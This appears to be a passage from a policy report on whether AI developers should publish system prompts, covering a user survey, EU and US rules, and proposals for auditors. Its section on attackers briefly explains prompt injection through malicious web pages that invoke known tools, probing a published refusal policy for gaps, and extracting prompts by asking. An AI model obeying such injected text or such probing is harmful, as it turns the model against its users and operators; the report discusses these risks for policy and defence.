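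Most participants wanted transparency even though many accepted arguments against publishing prompts. About 73% considered security risks a valid reason not to publish, 57% the potential for misuse and 40% political weaponisation. They worried least about legal liability and protecting a company's brand.

Participants disagreed about what companies should show. The complete prompt was the most popular form at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. People who wanted the information in the settings menu mostly preferred the full text, while a summary was more popular at the start of a new chat. The most popular times to see the information were at first use (60%), after a system update (55%) and on demand in the settings (55%). Anthropic publishes its prompts on a documentation site and xAI on a code-sharing site. Both sites suit researchers better than people who open an app to ask a question.

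Of the participants, 79% also wanted at least one form of control over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit the text freely. Most preferred limited options, such as setting their preferences or choosing between presets. These options would give testers more configurations to record.

The survey is good evidence that its participants favour disclosure in principle. With 109 people, the margin of error on the 89% who wanted at least some transparency is about 6 points, provided they represent the wider public. They may not, since 44% used AI at least daily, and the average participant rated their knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100. Participants were also taught about system prompts before being asked whether they wanted to see them, and saying yes required nothing of them. The results don't show how many would open the page.

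### Attackers, trade secrets and false reassurance

Neumann, Pi and Singh list several reasons for developers to keep prompts secret, including preventing prompt injection (instructions that attackers hide in text the model reads) and stopping users from finding ways around safety rules. The second concern is strongest when much of the protection is in the prompt. For example, xAI puts its refusal policy in the system prompt, so someone who knows the exact wording can look for requests that it doesn't cover. Disclosing tool descriptions creates a related risk, because an attacker who knows a tool's exact name and parameters can write a malicious web page that tells the model to use it.

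One argument for publishing system prompts and tool descriptions is that secrecy doesn't keep them from attackers. In July 2025 the CHI researchers drew on five GitHub collections of system prompts, each with more than 7,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and the largest with about 66,000. Willison got Claude's tool descriptions by asking for them. An attacker can also work with an imperfect copy, since it is easy to see whether an attack succeeds, but an auditor needs the correct text because a wrong one can produce plausible but misleading results. Secrecy therefore probably hinders honest testers more than it hinders attackers.

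This reply is persuasive for prompts that people can extract easily, but it's untested as a general claim. The paired audits did not measure whether attacks succeed more often against products with published prompts. The reply also doesn't apply to filters, because users can't extract a filter's rules by asking for them. A company could publish its prompts and keep the details of its classifiers secret.

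Commercial secrecy is a weak objection to publishing system prompts for the largest developers. xAI lets anyone reuse its prompts, and competitors can read extracted copies of everyone else's. The objection is stronger for small businesses. Of the 1,309 prompts in the CHI dataset, 1,107 were for single-purpose chatbots, mostly built on platforms such as OpenAI's CustomGPT, and the prompt may be most of what the maker of such a chatbot has created. These makers could show their prompts to auditors in confidence, much as the EU's code of practice has developers include the system prompt in their model reports. A company could also publish a hash of each prompt on the day it goes live and release the text later. Anyone could then confirm that the company hadn't changed the text in the meantime, but not that its servers had used it.

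The best-supported objection to publishing system prompts is that it can falsely reassure people, as Grok's incomplete prompt did in July 2025. Without a published prompt, people looking for the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts would at least have known they were guessing.

Companies can also gain a reputation for openness from an incomplete disclosure. When Anthropic started its log, Alastair Paterson, who runs the data protection firm Harmonic Security, said the company seemed to be positioning itself as more open than OpenAI and Google, according to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*. A commercial motive doesn't make the text inaccurate, but it gives a company little reason to point out what is missing. The institute's reviewers did not treat publishing prompts as a substitute for other kinds of openness. They gave xAI a D for information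 sharing and OpenAI a B-, although xAI publishes its prompts and OpenAI does not.

Anthropic now warns readers that the log covers one version of the prompt and that other chats use different ones, which partly answers this objection. It would take a developer little work to list which products and settings each text applies to and when it was last checked against the servers.

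## What laws, codes and reporting standards ask for

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts voluntarily. The closest thing to a legal duty is in the European Union, where large developers have agreed to show their prompts to a regulator. In the United States, a vendor can offer its system prompt as one way to meet the government's purchasing rules.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It adds further duties for the most advanced ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, fills in many details that the Act leaves open. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

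Companies that sign this chapter write a Model Report before they put a model on the market. Measure 7.1, point (4), requires the report to specify how the company intends the model to operate, including by "providing the system prompt" (item (d)).

The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company may not redact it unless a national security law requires this. The public gets at most a summary, published only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in broad terms, but it doesn't have to include the system prompt, so the clause doesn't directly give independent testers access to it.

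The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the prompt clause. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are not on the list.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. In his policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Alan Chan of the policy institute GovAI notes that the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. As a non-signatory, Meta could therefore leave the system prompt out of its documents, but it might have to justify the omission.

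The AI Office may also receive the prompt late or hold an old version. If the Office agrees, a company can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. The interim report covers the company's reasons for going ahead and any changes in the wider risks, but not the system prompt. After release, a company must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic's two published prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 are dated about three months apart, and the edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" lasted a few hours. Edits like these could be made and reversed between two reports.

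### Which prompt counts as "the system prompt"

One model can have many system prompts, and the code doesn't specify which one a company must provide. Chan argues that the code requires the prompts of all the company's own products that use the model, including its website, phone apps and API. His main reason is that the report is meant to let the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards suit the risks. A single prompt could mislead the Office. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, but its API prompt did not.

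The code's text gives Chan's reading some support. Its introduction says each measure should be interpreted in light of its aim, and its glossary says that "model" generally includes the versions in wide use. But the clause refers to "the system prompt" in the singular, and the introduction also says that the chapter concerns models, not AI systems, so a company could argue that one representative prompt is enough. Chan's brief is not legal advice, and neither the code nor the Commission's page about it settles the question.

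Chan suggests Measure 10.1 as a fallback if his reading fails. It says companies must keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems and give it to the AI Office on request. He thinks this description would probably include the system prompts. It might be more useful than the prompts alone, since it should also explain how the software components work together, and xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to one such component.

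The code defines a system prompt as the instructions, guidelines and contextual information that a model receives before the user's interaction begins. This definition seems broad enough to include tool descriptions, which Anthropic's public log leaves out, and the text that xAI adds to API requests. It is a poorer fit for text that a product inserts partway through a conversation. Chan thinks the clause leaves out prompts written by other companies that build on the model, because a developer can't foresee them before release.

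Chan also proposes ways to check that a submitted prompt is the one in use. The AI Office could ask the company to confirm it, compare it with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and request records of how the company prevents unauthorised edits. The records could be the most useful, because an extracted prompt may be inaccurate and a company may confirm a prompt without knowing that someone has changed it. xAI, for example, presumably didn't know about the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt when an employee made it.

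### Settings for evaluations

The chapter also covers the settings under which companies test their models. The table sets out what signatories must do about each one.

| Setting | What the chapter asks of signatories |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Include it in the Model Report, and give it to evaluators as appropriate |
| Model version | Describe the versions on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ |
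| Tools and scaffold | Match the expected use, for example with equivalent tools or scaffolding |
| Reasoning effort | Not named, but adjusting the computing power available during a test is one suggested technique |
| Sampling settings | Not named |
| Safeguards | Describe them, test them under attack, and compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model |
| Routing | Not named, but the AI Office can ask how the model fits into products |

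Signatories must use elicitation at least as good as a relevant attacker could manage, and it must also "match the expected use context". These aims can require different settings, and the chapter addresses this partly by asking for the comparison in the safeguards row. That comparison concerns systemic risks, of which every signatory must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A chatbot's habit of taking the user's side in a quarrel probably falls outside this list.

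The report must describe how the company ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities, and it must compare scores across settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If a sample contains the whole input, the AI Office can see whether the test used a system prompt. Seeing the input is a better check than reading a description, which might leave out a setting that the company thought unimportant.

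The chapter requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning that their results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Context validity is one part of this. A company can support a claim of external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from real use. Using a public API supports a separate claim, that others can reproduce the test. A company could therefore run a test that anyone can repeat but that is a poor guide to how its chat product behaves, and it would then have to explain the difference.

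### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they search and can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators get adequate computing power and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They also get information such as the system prompt, "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. The suggested minimum time for most evaluations is 20 business days.

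After release, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The list doesn't include the chat product, so an evaluator could receive everything on it through an API without encountering the router, memory feature or system prompt that the chat product uses. Companies must also monitor the model within their own products, but they do this themselves.

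The chapter protects these evaluators from legal and technical retaliation if they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. This could help researchers who worry that automated testing of a chat website breaks its terms of service. A company also normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria that it publishes, and the protections may not extend to anyone else. Researchers who audit a chatbot without an invitation, as Wang and colleagues appear to have done, could still face a blocked account or a legal complaint.

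### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, get access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

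Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the information a company has provided is insufficient (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined.

A further regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers the technical means by which companies must give access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes an earlier draft, under which the Commission would specify the means, components and conditions of access in each case, with options including internal access, model weights and hosting infrastructure. If the final text is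 similar, the Commission could get far more access than any outside auditor has had. But Article 92 concerns models, and an official who asked only for API access would find it as hard as everyone else to apply the results to a product.

The AI Office also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These should include products such as ChatGPT. The Office can request information about these systems as well as about models.

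The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday. The requests came a few weeks after a series of widely reported cybersecurity incidents at large AI developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the companies that received these requests.

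According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission would not say which model versions it planned to test. If it hosts only the model, it will learn about dangerous abilities but little about the configuration that Europeans use.

### American purchasing rules and state laws

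In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. Among other things, it says developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order told the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy, to let vendors show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

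A vendor can therefore satisfy the rule without showing its system prompt, which is one option among several. The office's December 2025 guidance requires every vendor to provide at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report problems, and a model, system or data card. These rules bind agencies directly and vendors through their contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. The order does not require publication, and the prompt in a government product may differ from the one in the consumer app.

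California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, does not mention system prompts or sampling settings. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a report when they release a model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators took part. They can do this without revealing which configuration they tested.

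The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. Replication would be hard without the settings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring much of its text closer to California's law.

### Voluntary standards for testers

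STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, comes closer to asking for a list of settings. It applies to evaluations of chemical and biological risks in developers' model reports. A report that follows it states the exact version tested, how that version relates to the released one, which safeguards were active, how the testers got around them, and how they elicited the model's abilities. That list suits tests of dangerous abilities but would be too short for a test of flattery, because flattery depends more on the system prompt.

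The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has published minimum conditions for third-party tests, which mostly concern the tester's relationship with the developer, such as its independence and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the higher levels, auditors see more of a company's private information and rely less on the company's own statements. An auditor could expect to confirm which configuration is in use only at those higher levels.

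None of these documents is binding by itself, but they would gain force if a regulator adopted them or developers wrote them into their contracts with evaluators.

### Proposals from the people who run audits

Researchers who have compared the API with the chat product suggest three remedies.

#### Endpoints that behave like the product

Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer API endpoints that match the chat product as closely as possible. This would save testers a lot of work. Wang and colleagues needed to send about 51,000 messages to chat websites, which would take about six weeks in a single queue at their rate limit, while an API could handle them in hours.

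The developer would bear most of the cost, since it would have to build the endpoint and update it whenever the product changed. Testers would pay for their requests, as they do now. The endpoint would also give attackers a quick way to test the product's filters, so a developer might reasonably limit access to approved researchers.

OpenAI has already tried something similar with its two chat endpoints, but Kirgis and colleagues found that they didn't behave like the website. Research cited by Wang and colleagues also suggests that the data Meta and TikTok must provide under another EU law may not faithfully represent what users see. Someone would still have to compare the endpoint with the real product from time to time. Kirgis and colleagues also call for openness about model updates, which would take a company almost no effort. EU signatories already send the AI Office a dated list of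 changes with each updated report.

#### A statement of the access path

Wang and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report say how the testers reached the model and in what deployment context. This proposal would take the least work, because testers already have most of the information and could record it in a paragraph: the date, the access surface, the model identifier, the system prompt (or a note that they set none), the tools, the sampling settings and reasoning effort, and any safeguards that were switched off. Wang and colleagues do much of this in their own paper, which gives the API identifier for each menu entry and the collection dates for each benchmark and model.

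The burden would fall on testers, and it is greater for those who study dangerous abilities, because a detailed account of a scaffold that succeeds at hacking could help criminals. Those testers could publish the basic settings and give the full method to the developer or a regulator. A statement of settings would let a reader compare two results and see which known settings differ, but it can't include text that the developer adds without telling anyone.

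#### Access to the layers in between

Wang and colleagues also argue that auditors need to see the "middle layers" between the model and the reply, including routing, retrieval, tool policies, personalisation and the processing of answers. An auditor who could change one layer at a time could find out why a product behaves differently from its API.

This is the most expensive proposal, and the developer would pay for nearly all of it. Engineers would have to make each layer separately adjustable without affecting customers, and the company would have to trust outsiders with information that could help attackers or competitors. Auditors would need secure facilities and would have to accept limits on what they publish. This kind of access is feasible for at least one layer, because developers have let the UK AI Security Institute switch off their cyber classifiers. Companies have less reason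 to do the same for a university team that studies flattery. The Commission may be able to compel access where it suspects a systemic risk, but for most of the behaviour that the paired audits measured, access would depend on the developer's goodwill.
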